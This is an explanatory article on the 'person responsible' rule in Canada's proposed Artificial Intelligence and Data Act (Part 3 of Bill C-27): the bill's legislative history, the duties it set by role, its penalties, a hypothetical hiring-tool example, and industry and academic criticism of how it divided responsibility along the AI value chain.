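# The "person responsible" in Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

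## What was AIDA, and what was the "person responsible" for?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law that would have put most of its duties on any "person responsible" for an AI system, meaning anyone who designed the system, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. The rule addressed a common problem in AI laws, which is how to divide safety duties among the several organisations that usually shape one system.

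Policy writers call this series of organisations the value chain. Its usual roles are:

- data suppliers, who collect, clean or label the data that a system learns from;
- model developers, who train a model, the component that recognises and reproduces patterns in data;
- system builders, who turn a model into a working product;
- sellers and distributors, who put the product in customers' hands;
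- operators, who run the system day to day and can adjust it or switch it off.

One company may fill all of these roles, or five companies may fill one each. If a tool that ranks job applicants marks women down, the cause may lie in the old hiring records that a supplier sold, the way the developer trained the model, or a cut-off score that the employer chose. When the minister behind AIDA appeared before MPs, one of them asked whether the developer or someone else would answer for a privacy violation, and complained that this was unclear (openparliament.ca).

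### The bill's course through Parliament

François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, tabled AIDA on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The first two parts dealt with privacy. One would have replaced the rules on how companies handle personal information, and the other would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under those rules. Both had appeared in an earlier bill that died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, but AIDA was new. Champagne told the House of Commons that many people had urged the government to recognise the growing role of algorithms, even beyond their use of personal information (openparliament.ca, *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*). All of AIDA is in clause 39 of the 40-clause bill, according to *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, a guide for parliamentarians (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022).

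The bill passed second reading, the stage at which MPs vote on a bill's principle and send it to committee, on 24 April 2023. MPs voted twice because the Speaker of the House of Commons had split the question the previous November so that they could vote on AIDA separately from the privacy parts. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, lists the results as 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the Speaker declared Part 3, which contained AIDA, carried last, so the 203 to 112 vote was the one on AIDA.

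C-27 then went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The committee held 34 meetings on the bill between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, according to the Parliament of Canada list. The first 21 took place before it began amending the text. During that earlier stage, Champagne sent the committee a full set of changes to AIDA in a letter dated 28 November 2023 from his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). The changes would have replaced the "person responsible" with duties set by role.

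Clause-by-clause study, in which a committee works through a bill and votes on each change, began on 8 April 2024. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that members postponed clause 1, the short title, and opened clause 2, which contained the new privacy act. The chair described the first vote as "the first of 156 amendments on clause 2" (transcript, openparliament.ca). By 6 May members were on a Conservative amendment numbered CPC-7 (openparliament.ca), and on 19 September they were on CPC-9 (House of Commons transcript). At the last meeting, on the morning of 26 September, they were still on clause 2, debating whether the Privacy Commissioner should impose penalties directly, between motions on a clean-technology fund and on subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries (House of Commons, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024).

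The committee therefore never reached clause 39 or voted on a change to AIDA's own text. It came closest in its first vote, when it passed, by 6 to 5, a government amendment numbering the privacy act's schedule "Schedule 1". An official explained that a Schedule 2 would follow for AIDA, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Champagne had accused the opposition parties of slowing the bill. Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, responded with a motion in which he accused Liberal members of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings to block amendments that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended. He then withdrew the motion. The dispute was about privacy law, and the committee had yet to reach AIDA.

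C-27 was still in committee when the session of Parliament ended on 6 January 2025, so the bill died. No company ever had to comply with AIDA and no court ever interpreted it. Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, tabled a successor to the bill's privacy reforms on 15 June 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026).

### The terms that carried the duties

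An *artificial intelligence system*, in the 2022 wording that the law firm Alexander Holburn reproduces, was a technological system that worked at least partly autonomously and processed data related to human activities, using machine learning, a neural network, a genetic algorithm "or another technique", to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition allowed a very wide range of techniques, but because the data had to relate to human activities, software that handled only geological readings would seem to fall outside it.

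The bill was harder to apply to a model on its own. Researchers often publish models as open-source software for others to build on. In a companion document explaining the bill, archived in full as AGORA's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, ISED wrote that such a model is not a complete AI system, so distributing it would not trigger the duties on making a system available for use. Releasing a fully working high-impact system would trigger them, even through open access. But ISED also counted developing the models used in a system as part of developing that system, which blurred the distinction between the two.

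Most of the duties applied only to a *high-impact system*, which the 2022 text defined as one that met criteria in regulations that did not yet exist. During the second-reading debate, one MP complained of tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca). ISED later said the factors it had in mind included the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could reasonably opt out, and how well another law already covered the risk. Its examples included systems that screen people for jobs or credit, and systems for biometric identification, online content recommendation, self-driving and medical triage.

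*Harm* meant physical or psychological injury to an individual, economic loss to an individual, or damage to an individual's property. Because each of these requires an affected individual, an AI system that damaged public trust in an election would have caused no "harm" unless particular people were harmed in one of these ways. The bill also used the terms "serious harm" and "material harm" without defining either, as Charland and colleagues point out, and it left "material harm" to regulations.

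*Biased output* was content, or a decision, recommendation or prediction, that treated an individual adversely and without justification on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. The treatment could be direct or indirect, and it could rest on a combination of grounds. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage. ISED used credit as an example of justification. A lender's system could take income into account because income is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan, even though it often correlates with race and gender. ISED would not have accepted a system that amplified the underlying correlation or used proxies for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness.

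The bill defined *person* to include partnerships, joint ventures, trusts, unincorporated associations and any other legal entity. Under that definition, two firms that set up a joint venture to build a system could not escape the Act by arguing that the venture was not a person. Individuals could also be responsible persons, and the bill set separate fines for them. ISED said it would not expect individual employees to carry obligations that belonged to the business as a whole.

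### Why the duties followed trade

Under the 2022 text, someone was a "person responsible" only if they acted "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce". *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the clause. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-27* (2022), a statement on the bill's implications for constitutional rights, describes AIDA's scope in the same terms.

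The phrase reflects the limits of federal power. Section 91(2) of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives Parliament power to regulate trade and commerce, while section 92(13) gives the provinces power over property and civil rights, which covers most contracts and most ordinary business inside a province. Since *Citizens Insurance v. Parsons*, an 1881 decision of the Privy Council in London, courts have read the federal power as covering trade that crosses a provincial or national border and, within tighter limits, general regulation of trade across the country. A federal act that reached every AI system in every local business would have risked a challenge from the provinces, so it was legally safer to regulate cross-border trade.

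The wording limited the Act's coverage. A university researcher who published a model for others to study was not trading, and ISED accepted that the Act would not apply. A company that built a system for its own use inside one province could at least have argued that it was outside the Act too. It is hard to say how many companies could have used that argument, but the number may have been small, because software sold or hosted online easily crosses provincial borders.

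The Act also excluded federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (Canada's signals intelligence agency). Regulations could have added other federal or provincial departments and agencies to the list. The exclusion for defence and intelligence applied regardless of who had made the product, so a private contractor's system would have dropped out of the Act once it came under the minister's control.

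### Accountability along the lifecycle

ISED published its companion document in March 2023, nine months after Champagne tabled the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023) dates it to 13 March, while the law firm BLG's *The AIDA companion document* (2023) dates it to 14 March. The archived copy is dated 16 June 2022, but that is the day the bill was tabled. The document had no legal force, but it is still the fullest statement of what the department thought the rule was for.

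According to ISED's companion document, AIDA identified four activities in the lifecycle of a high-impact system and placed obligations on the businesses that carried them out, to ensure "accountability at each point where risk may be introduced". Designing a system meant choosing its objectives, data and methods. Developing it meant processing the data, then training and testing the system. Making it available meant deploying a fully functional system, whether by selling it, offering access through a programming interface or releasing it to the public. Managing its operations meant supervising it in use, including starting it, stopping it and changing its settings.

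With the hiring tool, a law that covered only the developer would leave out an employer who set a bad cut-off score. If the employer alone were responsible, it would have to repair a fault in training data it had never seen.

In an example from ISED, a university researcher publishes a model and has no obligations under AIDA. Firm A trains that model on its own data, turns it into a high-impact system and puts it on the market, so it must meet the requirements for developing a system and making it available, such as testing it and giving buyers documentation. Firm B buys and runs the system, so it must check that its use suits the risks and limits that Firm A documented, monitor the system and publish a description of it. If the system then causes harm, Firm B is liable only if it failed in its own duties as the operator. ISED also intended each business's responsibility for monitoring to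 be proportionate to its influence over the risk.

Most of this sensible division of labour was not in the bill. ISED expected to write the specific requirements for each activity into regulations after the bill passed. Regulations would also have set the criteria for a high-impact system, the meaning of material harm, the records businesses had to keep, the qualifications of auditors and the whole scheme of administrative penalties. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) compared AIDA to "morphable puzzle pieces with no pictures of the puzzle on the box". Even the Department of Justice had to rely partly on future regulations when it assessed the bill's effect on freedom of expression, and those regulations would themselves have to meet constitutional standards.

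ISED argued that leaving so much to regulations would let it identify high-impact systems precisely, stay compatible with foreign rules such as the European Union's AI Act, and update the criteria as the technology advanced. It planned six months of consultation, twelve months of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more months before the first regulations took effect, so AIDA could not apply before 2025. That timetable was to start at Royal Assent, the final step in making a bill law, but C-27 never received it.

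## Who owed which duties under the 2022 text?

Section 5(2) of the Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined a "person responsible" by four activities: to "design, develop or make available for use" an AI system "or manage its operation".

Because "or" joins the four activities, any one of them was enough to make a company responsible for a system. A company that only designed a system had the same status as one that designed, built, sold and ran it. The text did not rank the activities or name a lead company. It also had no rule for dividing the work among several responsible companies and no exemption for a company with a small part. The companies could have agreed in a contract who would run the tests and who would pay if something went wrong, but each would still have been answerable to the minister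 for its own compliance.

Unlike AIDA, the European Union's draft AI Act placed its main duties on providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market or into service, and gave proportionate duties to users, importers and distributors (Hearn and Young, 2022, *Comparison of key provisions in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). Only providers had to report serious incidents, whereas under AIDA every person responsible for a high-impact system had to report material harm.

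The bill's definition of a person responsible plainly includes anyone who manages an AI system's operation, but this role was easy to overlook. Charland and colleagues omit it from their guide for parliamentarians, where they describe the person responsible as someone who designs a system, develops it or makes it available for use.

### Regulated activities and data suppliers

AIDA also had a wider category for anyone who carried out a *regulated activity*. Regulated activities included the same four activities and added "processing or making available for use any data relating to human activities" in order to design, develop or use an AI system. Sookman calls this category a "superset" of the people responsible for AI systems. The law firm TDS says the Act covered everyone from those who provide training data to those who manage a system's operation.

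A firm that sold or cleaned training data therefore carried out a regulated activity without necessarily becoming a person responsible, and its duties were light. If it handled anonymized data, it had to set up measures for how it anonymized, used and managed that data, and keep general records of those measures. Otherwise, it would have had almost nothing to record, because section 10 required records only of the duties that applied to the firm.

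BLG (2022) points out that the duty on anonymized data was not limited to high-impact systems. AIDA did not define "anonymized", however.

The words "or using" also widened the category. A business that fed its customers' or job applicants' data into someone else's AI system was processing data to use that system. If it did so in the course of cross-border trade, it carried out a regulated activity even if it had no control over the system.

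### The duties

The table groups the duties in sections 6 to 12 by who owed them.

| Who owed the duty | What they had to do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone carrying out a regulated activity who processed or supplied anonymized data | Set up measures for anonymizing, using and managing the data | 6 |
| Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | Keep records of their measures under sections 6, 8 and 9 and their reasons under section 7, where these applied | 10 |
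| A person responsible for any AI system | Assess whether the system was high-impact | 7 |
| A person responsible for a high-impact system | Set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | 8 |
| A person responsible for a high-impact system | Monitor whether people followed those measures and whether they worked | 9 |
| A person responsible for a high-impact system | Notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm | 12 |
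| Anyone who made a high-impact system available | Publish a plain-language description of its intended use and outputs, and the mitigation measures | 11(1) |
| Anyone who managed the operation of a high-impact system | Publish a plain-language description of its actual use and outputs, and the mitigation measures | 11(2) |

One company could appear in several rows. Gowling WLG, another law firm, grouped the duties under five categories of people and warned that a person might have responsibilities under more than one.

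The broadest duty on responsible persons was in section 7, which required them to assess whether each AI system covered by the Act was high-impact. A company responsible for a film-recommendation tool, for example, had to assess it before concluding that it was not high-impact. If three companies were responsible for the same system, all three had to assess it. The text had no rule for disagreements between them.

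Under section 9, a company had to monitor the measures that section 8 required of it, but not anyone else's. It also had to monitor whether its measures were effective, which could depend on what happened after it no longer controlled the system.

Only section 11 divided a duty by role. A seller had to publish a description of how people were meant to use the system, and an operator had to publish a description of how they actually used it. A company that designed or developed a system, but neither supplied nor ran it, did not have to publish anything. Both descriptions had to cover the mitigation measures "established under section 8 in respect of" the system. That wording is not limited to the publisher's own measures, so an operator might have had to describe the developer's measures too.

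Most of these duties applied "in accordance with the regulations". In *Regulating AI in Canada* (2023), the law professor Teresa Scassa sets out who would have written those regulations. The Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, would have made the rules on assessing, mitigating and monitoring risk, and the minister would have made those on records, published descriptions and notices of harm.

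### The measures ISED suggested

In the companion document that AGORA archived, ISED gave examples of the measures that the regulations might require for each activity:

- For design, a company would assess the risks of using AI in the intended context and decide whether AI was appropriate at all. It would check whether its choice of data could introduce bias, and decide how far people needed to be able to interpret the system's results.
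- For development, it would document the data and models, test the system and retrain it if necessary. It would also build in ways for people to oversee the system, and write down its appropriate uses and limits.
- For making a system available, it would keep proof that it had met the design and development requirements, give users documentation about the data and the system's limits, and assess the risks of the way it was supplying the system.
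- For managing operations, it would log and monitor output as the context required, make sure that people were overseeing the system, and intervene when necessary.

ISED expected companies to meet the design and development requirements before anyone made a system available. It did not expect a small firm to have the same governance structures and procedures as a large one.

These suggestions are much easier to apply than section 5(2) because each one fits what a company in that role would normally do. But section 8 of the bill itself gave designers and operators the same duty, in the same words.

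### Orders, fines and the due diligence defence

The minister could order anyone carrying out a regulated activity to hand over their general records. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken sections 6 to 12 or disobeyed an order for records, the minister could order that person to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor, at their own expense. The minister could then order them to address anything in the audit report.

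Section 17 gave the minister the strongest power. The minister could order any person responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The order could not require a company to stop designing or developing a system. The power also depended on "harm", which AIDA defined separately from biased output. Scassa, quoted by Sookman, argues that a judge might therefore read the power as excluding bias. On that reading, discrimination alone would not have justified an order, although a resulting economic loss might have.

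The regulatory offences listed in section 30 did not include disobeying an order. The minister could instead file the order with the Federal Court, which could then enforce it as its own.

Breaking any of sections 6 to 12 was an offence. The maximum fine depended on whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, or by summary conviction, which is simpler:

| | On indictment | On summary conviction |
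|---|---|---|
| Company or other organisation | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | The greater of $5 million and 2% of gross global revenue |
| Individual | An amount at the court's discretion | $50,000 |

The percentage would have applied to revenue from the financial year before sentencing. On indictment, it would have raised the maximum fine only for companies with revenue above about $333 million. A company with revenue of $2 billion could have been fined up to $60 million. A start-up with revenue of $4 million could have been fined up to $10 million, more than twice its annual revenue, although a court could have set a much lower fine.

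Prosecutors had to prove the breach beyond a reasonable doubt, but not that the company meant to break the rules. The company could then avoid conviction by establishing that it had "exercised due diligence to prevent the commission of the offence". Proof that an employee or agent had committed the offence was enough to convict the company, unless it showed that the offence was committed without its knowledge or consent.

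The due diligence defence would probably have settled much of what section 5(2) left open, because a court could have considered what a model developer or an operator could reasonably have known and controlled, and expected different things of each. But a company could have used the defence only after being charged, so it would have been little help in deciding beforehand which tests to run. The defence also applied only to offences. Regulations would have determined which defences were available against administrative penalties, which the regulator could have imposed without a prosecution.

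ISED intended to begin with education and voluntary compliance. The minister could have referred a case to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada, which would have decided whether to prosecute.

AIDA also created criminal offences that could apply to anyone, whether or not they were a person responsible. One covered making a system available while knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if it then caused such harm. A company convicted on indictment faced a fine of up to the greater of $25 million and 5% of global revenue, and an individual faced up to five years less a day in prison.

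### An example: a résumé-screening tool

Suppose that five invented companies have a part in a tool that scores job applicants:

- A model maker in Montréal trains a language model and publishes it as open-source software.
- A labelling firm in Halifax goes through 50,000 old résumés and marks which applicants got the job.
- A software firm in Toronto trains the model further on those résumés, turns it into a screening tool and sells subscriptions across Canada.
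- A cloud host in Vancouver rents the software firm the servers that run the tool.
- An employer, a grocery chain with stores only in Manitoba, subscribes to the tool, sets a cut-off score and interviews the applicants who score above it.

Suppose also that the regulations make hiring tools high-impact, as ISED's examples suggested they might.

The software firm designs and develops the tool and sells it across provincial borders, so it is clearly a person responsible and must also publish a description of the tool's intended use. If the firm monitors the tool in use, adjusts its settings and can switch it off, it probably manages the tool's operation too. It would then have to publish a description of how customers actually use the tool.

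The model maker can rely on ISED's view that an open-source model alone is not a complete AI system. Section 5(2) gives that view some support because it mentions systems but not models. But a language model could meet the definition of an AI system by itself, since it uses a neural network to process data related to human activities and generate content. The minister could also point out that ISED counted work on a system's models as system development. The model maker could reply that ISED also wrote, in AGORA's copy of the companion document, that research and the development of methodologies were not in themselves regulated activities.

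Unlike the university researcher in ISED's example, a company that gives away a model to attract paying customers would find it hard to argue that its work is not commercial. If the model maker sold a working general-purpose system through a programming interface, it would probably be a person responsible. It would then have to assess whether its system was high-impact, perhaps without knowing that anyone was using it to screen résumés. ISED expected developers of such systems to document and address risks of bias and harmful content, because end users have little influence over how the systems work. Critics objected that companies could not meet such duties.

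The labelling firm carries out a regulated activity because it processes data about people in order to develop an AI system. Whether it is also a person responsible depends on what "develop" means. ISED listed "processing datasets" as part of system development, which would make the firm responsible for the whole tool under section 5(2). The bill's structure suggests a narrower meaning, because the definition of a regulated activity lists data processing separately from developing a system, and section 5(2) repeats only the second part of that list. If all data processing counted as development, there would have been little reason to list it separately. A court would probably have preferred the narrower reading, under which the firm owes duties only if the résumés are anonymized. Privacy law would apply to résumés that still identified people.

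The cloud host is probably not a person responsible. It can stop the tool by shutting down its servers, but ISED treated stopping a system as part of supervising it in use, and a company that only rents out servers does not normally supervise its customers' software. The host could not be certain of this, because the bill did not define "manage its operation". It might also carry out a regulated activity, since its servers process applicants' data so that employers can use the tool.

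The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, cited by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, uses a definition that excludes "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. AIDA had no such exclusion. A host that supplied more than servers would also have had a weaker case for not being a "person responsible". Sookman notes that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all offer cloud services for training and deploying models. A company that helps to build a system in this way looks more like a developer.

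The employer's status is less clear. Using a system is not one of the four activities, so an employer that simply received a ranked list might not be a person responsible. But this employer, a grocery chain, sets the cut-off score, and ISED counted "altering parameters" for a system's operation in context as managing it. BLG went further, giving "organizations putting it to use" as an example of people who manage operations. On either reading, the chain manages the tool's operation, so it must assess and mitigate risks, monitor its mitigation measures and publish a description of how it uses the tool.

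The employer could still argue that it does not act in the course of interprovincial trade because, although it bought the tool from an Ontario company, it uses the tool to hire people in Manitoba for shops there. In slides for a May 2023 conference, Scassa (2023) described AIDA as applying across industries "as long as there is an element" of interprovincial or international trade. The subscription might be such an element. The employer would reply that the test in section 5(2) is whether it *manages the tool* in the course of such trade, which is different from buying it from another province. The bill did not settle the point. If the employer won, the minister could order the software firm to stop supplying the tool but could not use section 17 to order the employer to stop using it.

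Suppose the tool marks women down because the old hiring decisions favoured men. The software firm would need to show it had taken reasonable steps to find and reduce the bias, perhaps by comparing scores for men and women before it sold the tool. The employer, if it was a person responsible, would need to show it had followed the software firm's instructions and checked its own results. If the regulations treated lost job opportunities as material harm, both would have to notify the minister, since the bill had no provision for one company to report for the others. The labelling firm had accurately marked who got each job. On the narrower reading of "develop", it would have broken no duty, even though training on its labels led the tool to favour men.

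## Why did critics say the rule blurred responsibility?

Critics said the rule made every company in the value chain responsible for a whole AI system without specifying each company's part of the work. Some also argued that it gave companies duties they could not carry out. Sookman, a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, made this argument at length in January 2023. He was writing about the 2022 text, because the government did not publish the full text of its amendments until ten months later.

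The argument has five steps:

1. Everyone who designed, developed, supplied or operated a high-impact system had the same duties to mitigate risks, monitor the results and report harm.
2. A company can do these things only if it knows how people use the system and has some control over that use.
3. Many designers and suppliers have neither the knowledge nor the control.
4. Failing to carry out a duty was an offence.
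5. The bill would therefore have exposed some companies to prosecution for failing to do things they could not do.

### Did every role have the same duties?

Only the duty to publish a description of the system online depended on a company's role. A company that only designed a system did not have to publish one, but it otherwise had the same duties as a company that ran the system.

Sookman thought the drafters had borrowed the idea from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its AI principles divide a system's life into phases, from design to operation, and use the term "AI actors" for everyone actively involved in any phase. The term works well for describing an industry, but a law that covers the same people must also specify what each of them has to do, and the 2022 text barely did. In Sookman's view, it was written as if companies would share information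 and responsibility on every project, whether or not anyone ever deployed the system.

### What suppliers know about their customers

Sookman's best example is a cloud machine-learning service, which rents out tools that customers use to train and run their own models. The provider cannot see how every customer uses these tools. He compared it to a neutral intermediary, which the law does not usually hold accountable for what its users do unless it learns of a problem and fails to act. A company that licenses an algorithm for someone else to customise is in a similar position.

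One customer of such a service might screen job applicants while another sorts clams from scallops. The provider has to know what each customer uses the service for before it can assess whether either system is high-impact. To monitor whether its measures against bias are working, it needs the applicants' scores, broken down by sex or race. To notify the minister of harm, it has to find out that someone was harmed. The employer may be the only one with this information, and their contract may forbid the provider to look at it.

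Nicole Foster, who directs global AI policy and Canadian public policy at Amazon Web Services, described a similar limit to MPs on 7 February 2024. She said the only way to find out whether a model suits a particular use is to test it for that use with the customer's own data, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 109* (2024). She was answering a question about a possible federal registry of generative models, not commenting on the 2022 text. But her company is one of the cloud providers Sookman had named, and she said more than 100,000 organisations used its AI and machine-learning services.

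Suppliers can still prevent some problems. Adrian Schauer, chief executive of the home-care software company AlayaCare, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 December 2023 that developers should have to show care in choosing their training data. His example, recorded in the committee's *Evidence Number 101* (2023), was facial recognition that works poorly for Indigenous people because developers trained it on too few of their faces. A developer can correct that before it has any customers. But Schauer warned against placing "inappropriate accountability" on model developers, because he thought whoever uses a tool to allocate care should answer for how they allocate it.

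Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, told the same hearing that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of Schauer's. He argued that because some risks come from the model itself, regulating each application separately would fail, and that developers should be responsible for developing their systems safely.

Both men spoke a week after the amendments came out, and neither was defending the 2022 rule. However, their evidence limits the argument that suppliers could not comply with it. A supplier that does not know its customers has a good objection to monitoring and reporting duties, but a weaker one to mitigating risks, because some of that work comes before any sale. Suppliers also keep some control after a sale, because they can set terms of use and close the accounts of customers who break them.

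Two of Sookman's other examples are less convincing. One is a company that sells a finished application, such as a tool that helps shoppers find products. He wrote that, to comply, it might have to make contracts to receive "reams of data" from its customers, possibly including personal data. That would make compliance expensive but not impossible. The stronger objection is that AIDA could have led software sellers to collect personal information they would otherwise never have seen, even though the first part of the same bill was a privacy law.

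The other example is open-source software, much of which comes from students, academics and hobbyists who have no compliance department. ISED largely addressed this two months later by excluding models published on their own from the duties on suppliers, and the rule did not cover volunteers who were not engaged in trade anyway. The problem remained for a business that released a complete high-impact system for free.

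### Could regulations have separated the roles?

The government mainly replied that regulations would give each role suitable duties. In the companion document, as AGORA reproduces it, ISED promised "distinct obligations" for the different regulated activities. It wrote that a company would not have the same duties as an operator if it only designed or developed a system and had "no practical ability to monitor" it afterwards.

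Sookman had anticipated this reply. He wrote that regulations could define a high-impact system, but that the definition of a person responsible was "hard coded" in the Act. He doubted that regulations could distinguish between a designer and an operator if the Act did not, though he raised this as a question and added that Parliament could clarify the point before passing the bill.

He was probably half right, because regulations cannot contradict the Act that authorises them but can fill in its details. Section 8 required "measures" to deal with risk, in accordance with the regulations. Cabinet could have prescribed a short list of measures for designers and a long one for operators without contradicting the Act.

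A regulation that excused designers from monitoring altogether would have been much easier to challenge, because section 9 put that duty on every person responsible for a high-impact system. Regulations had even less room to adjust the duty to notify the minister, although the words "as soon as feasible" might have protected a company that had not yet heard of the harm. Section 11 also weakened the government's position because it distinguished suppliers from operators. A court might have concluded that the drafters meant to treat everyone alike in the sections without that distinction.

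In April 2023, after ISED had published its companion document, Sookman (2023) summed up the document's answer to the impossibility argument as "trust us" in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*. He wrote that ISED's assurances that measures, actions, accountability and governance would all be "appropriate" offered little insight into what the regulations would require. He argued that no one would accept a new Income Tax Act that left the minister to decide who paid tax and on what income, accompanied by an "Income Tax Companion Document" explaining the general idea.

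ISED's plan for dividing the work was reasonable, and a later government might have followed it closely in the regulations. But the plan had no legal force, so a company deciding in 2023 whether to build a product in Canada could not rely on it.

Not everyone in the industry disliked the open-ended text. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy for Canada, appeared alongside Foster in February 2024 and said her concern was with the amendments. She thought the original bill would have let Canada settle many issues in regulations and stay aligned with other countries. She was talking about international alignment and did not mention the person responsible.

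### Would a court have convicted a company for something it could not do?

A cloud provider that had taken all reasonable care would probably have had a good defence even if a customer's system discriminated, because AIDA's due diligence defence followed the Canadian courts' existing approach to strict liability. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the rubbish polluted nearby water. The Supreme Court of Canada held that for strict liability offences, the prosecution need prove only the prohibited act, but defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care.

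Sookman mentions the defence when he summarises the penalties but not when he argues that the duties were impossible to meet, which is the main gap in his case. ISED suggested that prosecution was for serious cases, such as a firm that refused to comply even after the minister had ordered it to.

The due diligence defence would still have left companies with some risk. A company would have had to prove its own diligence, and it would have been hard to know in advance how much care was enough. A minister with reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules could also have ordered an audit before any court considered whether it had been careful.

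Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 5 December 2023 that courts look to what regulators demand of an industry when deciding what counts as due diligence. She and her colleague Céline Castets-Renard had based their brief on the amendments, but the point applies equally to the 2022 text. Until regulations specified what a designer or a cloud provider should do, neither could be sure that a due diligence defence would succeed.

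### What companies told the government and the committee

The Information Technology Industry Council, an international trade association for technology companies, complained that the rule was unclear. In a brief to the committee dated 28 November 2023, ITI (2023) asked whether the developer, the manager or both would have to meet the requirements if one organisation developed a system and sold it to another that managed it.

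Under the 2022 text, both did, but the text left open how they could divide the work. On this point, ITI wrote that companies in an AI supply chain may not know that some of the others exist or how the others are using their products. It therefore wanted a "safe harbor" for organisations that had conducted due diligence. The bill already had such a defence to prosecution, so the request would have mattered mainly for administrative penalties.

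ITI proposed dividing responsibility between two roles. A *developer* produces the model or system, and so chooses the training data and controls the testing. A *deployer* decides what people use it for and how. Developers would handle risks in the model, while deployers would handle the risks of a particular use, with information from the developer.

ITI's brief has the same date as the minister's letter containing the full amendments, but ITI was responding to the 2022 text and to an outline the minister had sent on 3 October. That outline already proposed dividing the duties by role, which ITI welcomed.

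In an annex to the minister's letter, ISED summarised the feedback it had received. Organisations that developed AI systems were worried about being accountable for what happened after deployment, and their main concern was obligations "beyond their operational scope or capabilities". ISED did not name the organisations, give their number, or say that they were right about the law. But the summary shows that developers themselves had complained to the department, and ISED presented replacing "persons responsible" as its response.

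Amazon was one of the companies that complained. When the Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked about meetings held since the government tabled the bill, Foster told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that Amazon had asked for "greater clarity for developers and deployers" about their responsibilities. She felt the minister's amendment reflected those comments. She also said the government had not consulted Amazon before it tabled AIDA. Witnesses from Meta, Microsoft and Google said the same about their own companies, though Google's witness added "to my knowledge".

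Companies that agreed on the need to divide responsibility had yet to agree on how to divide it. Foster used the same two labels as ITI but defined developers as those who make general-purpose systems or services available. Amazon offers customers models made by other companies, including Cohere and Anthropic. It would seem to be the developer of those models under Foster's definition, because it makes them available, but it is not their developer under ITI's.

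Many of these companies sell models and cloud services, and would have gained from a rule that moved duties towards their customers. This interest is a reason to look for the same complaint from people with less at stake, though it does not make the complaint wrong.

### Did anyone fear that nobody would be answerable?

No civil-society or academic witness seems to have told the committee that a rule making everybody responsible might let each company blame the others. Quaid came closest at the December 2023 hearing, when she warned that a poorly designed law could create "structural immunity from accountability". She explained that to convict an organisation, prosecutors must know who made which decision, and an AI company could keep that hidden. Such secrecy could defeat a prosecution even if the law gave the whole duty to one company.

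Other critics focused on who would enforce the law and who had shaped it. On 9 November 2023, before the full amendments came out, a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the AI and data commissioner should be independent because the bill left so much to regulation. Erica Ifill, a journalist who appeared with Quaid, also objected that the commissioner would depend on the minister and that the bill overlooked harm to whole communities.

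The *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee* (December 2023), published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, complained of a process biased towards "narrow industry interests" and asked the committee to restart its AIDA hearings so that witnesses could address the amendments. Business groups also complained about consultation. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *AIDA Amendments Response* (2024) says that the Chamber recommended in September 2023 that Parliament consider separating AIDA from the rest of the bill to allow more consultation.

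Alexandre Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company and incoming co-chair of a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, thought that AIDA covered too little of the value chain. Testifying on 7 December 2023 about both the bill and the amendments, he said that the act failed to address data collection, annotation and engineering, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Sookman, by contrast, had complained that the duties could reach the "entire ecosystem". Both criticisms had some basis in the 2022 text, which included data suppliers in its definition of a regulated activity but imposed very few duties on them.

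### Contracts between companies

If several companies are responsible for one system, each will want promises from the others. The software firm in the résumé-screening example would want test results from the model maker and regular reports from the employer. It would probably also want an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the firm's losses from another company's mistakes. Sookman predicted in 2023 that AIDA could require an "unprecedented" amount of such contracting, and that some companies would fail to agree on terms. He added that some foreign companies might stop using Canadian developers for systems they meant to deploy internationally, because developers elsewhere would not have the same burdens.

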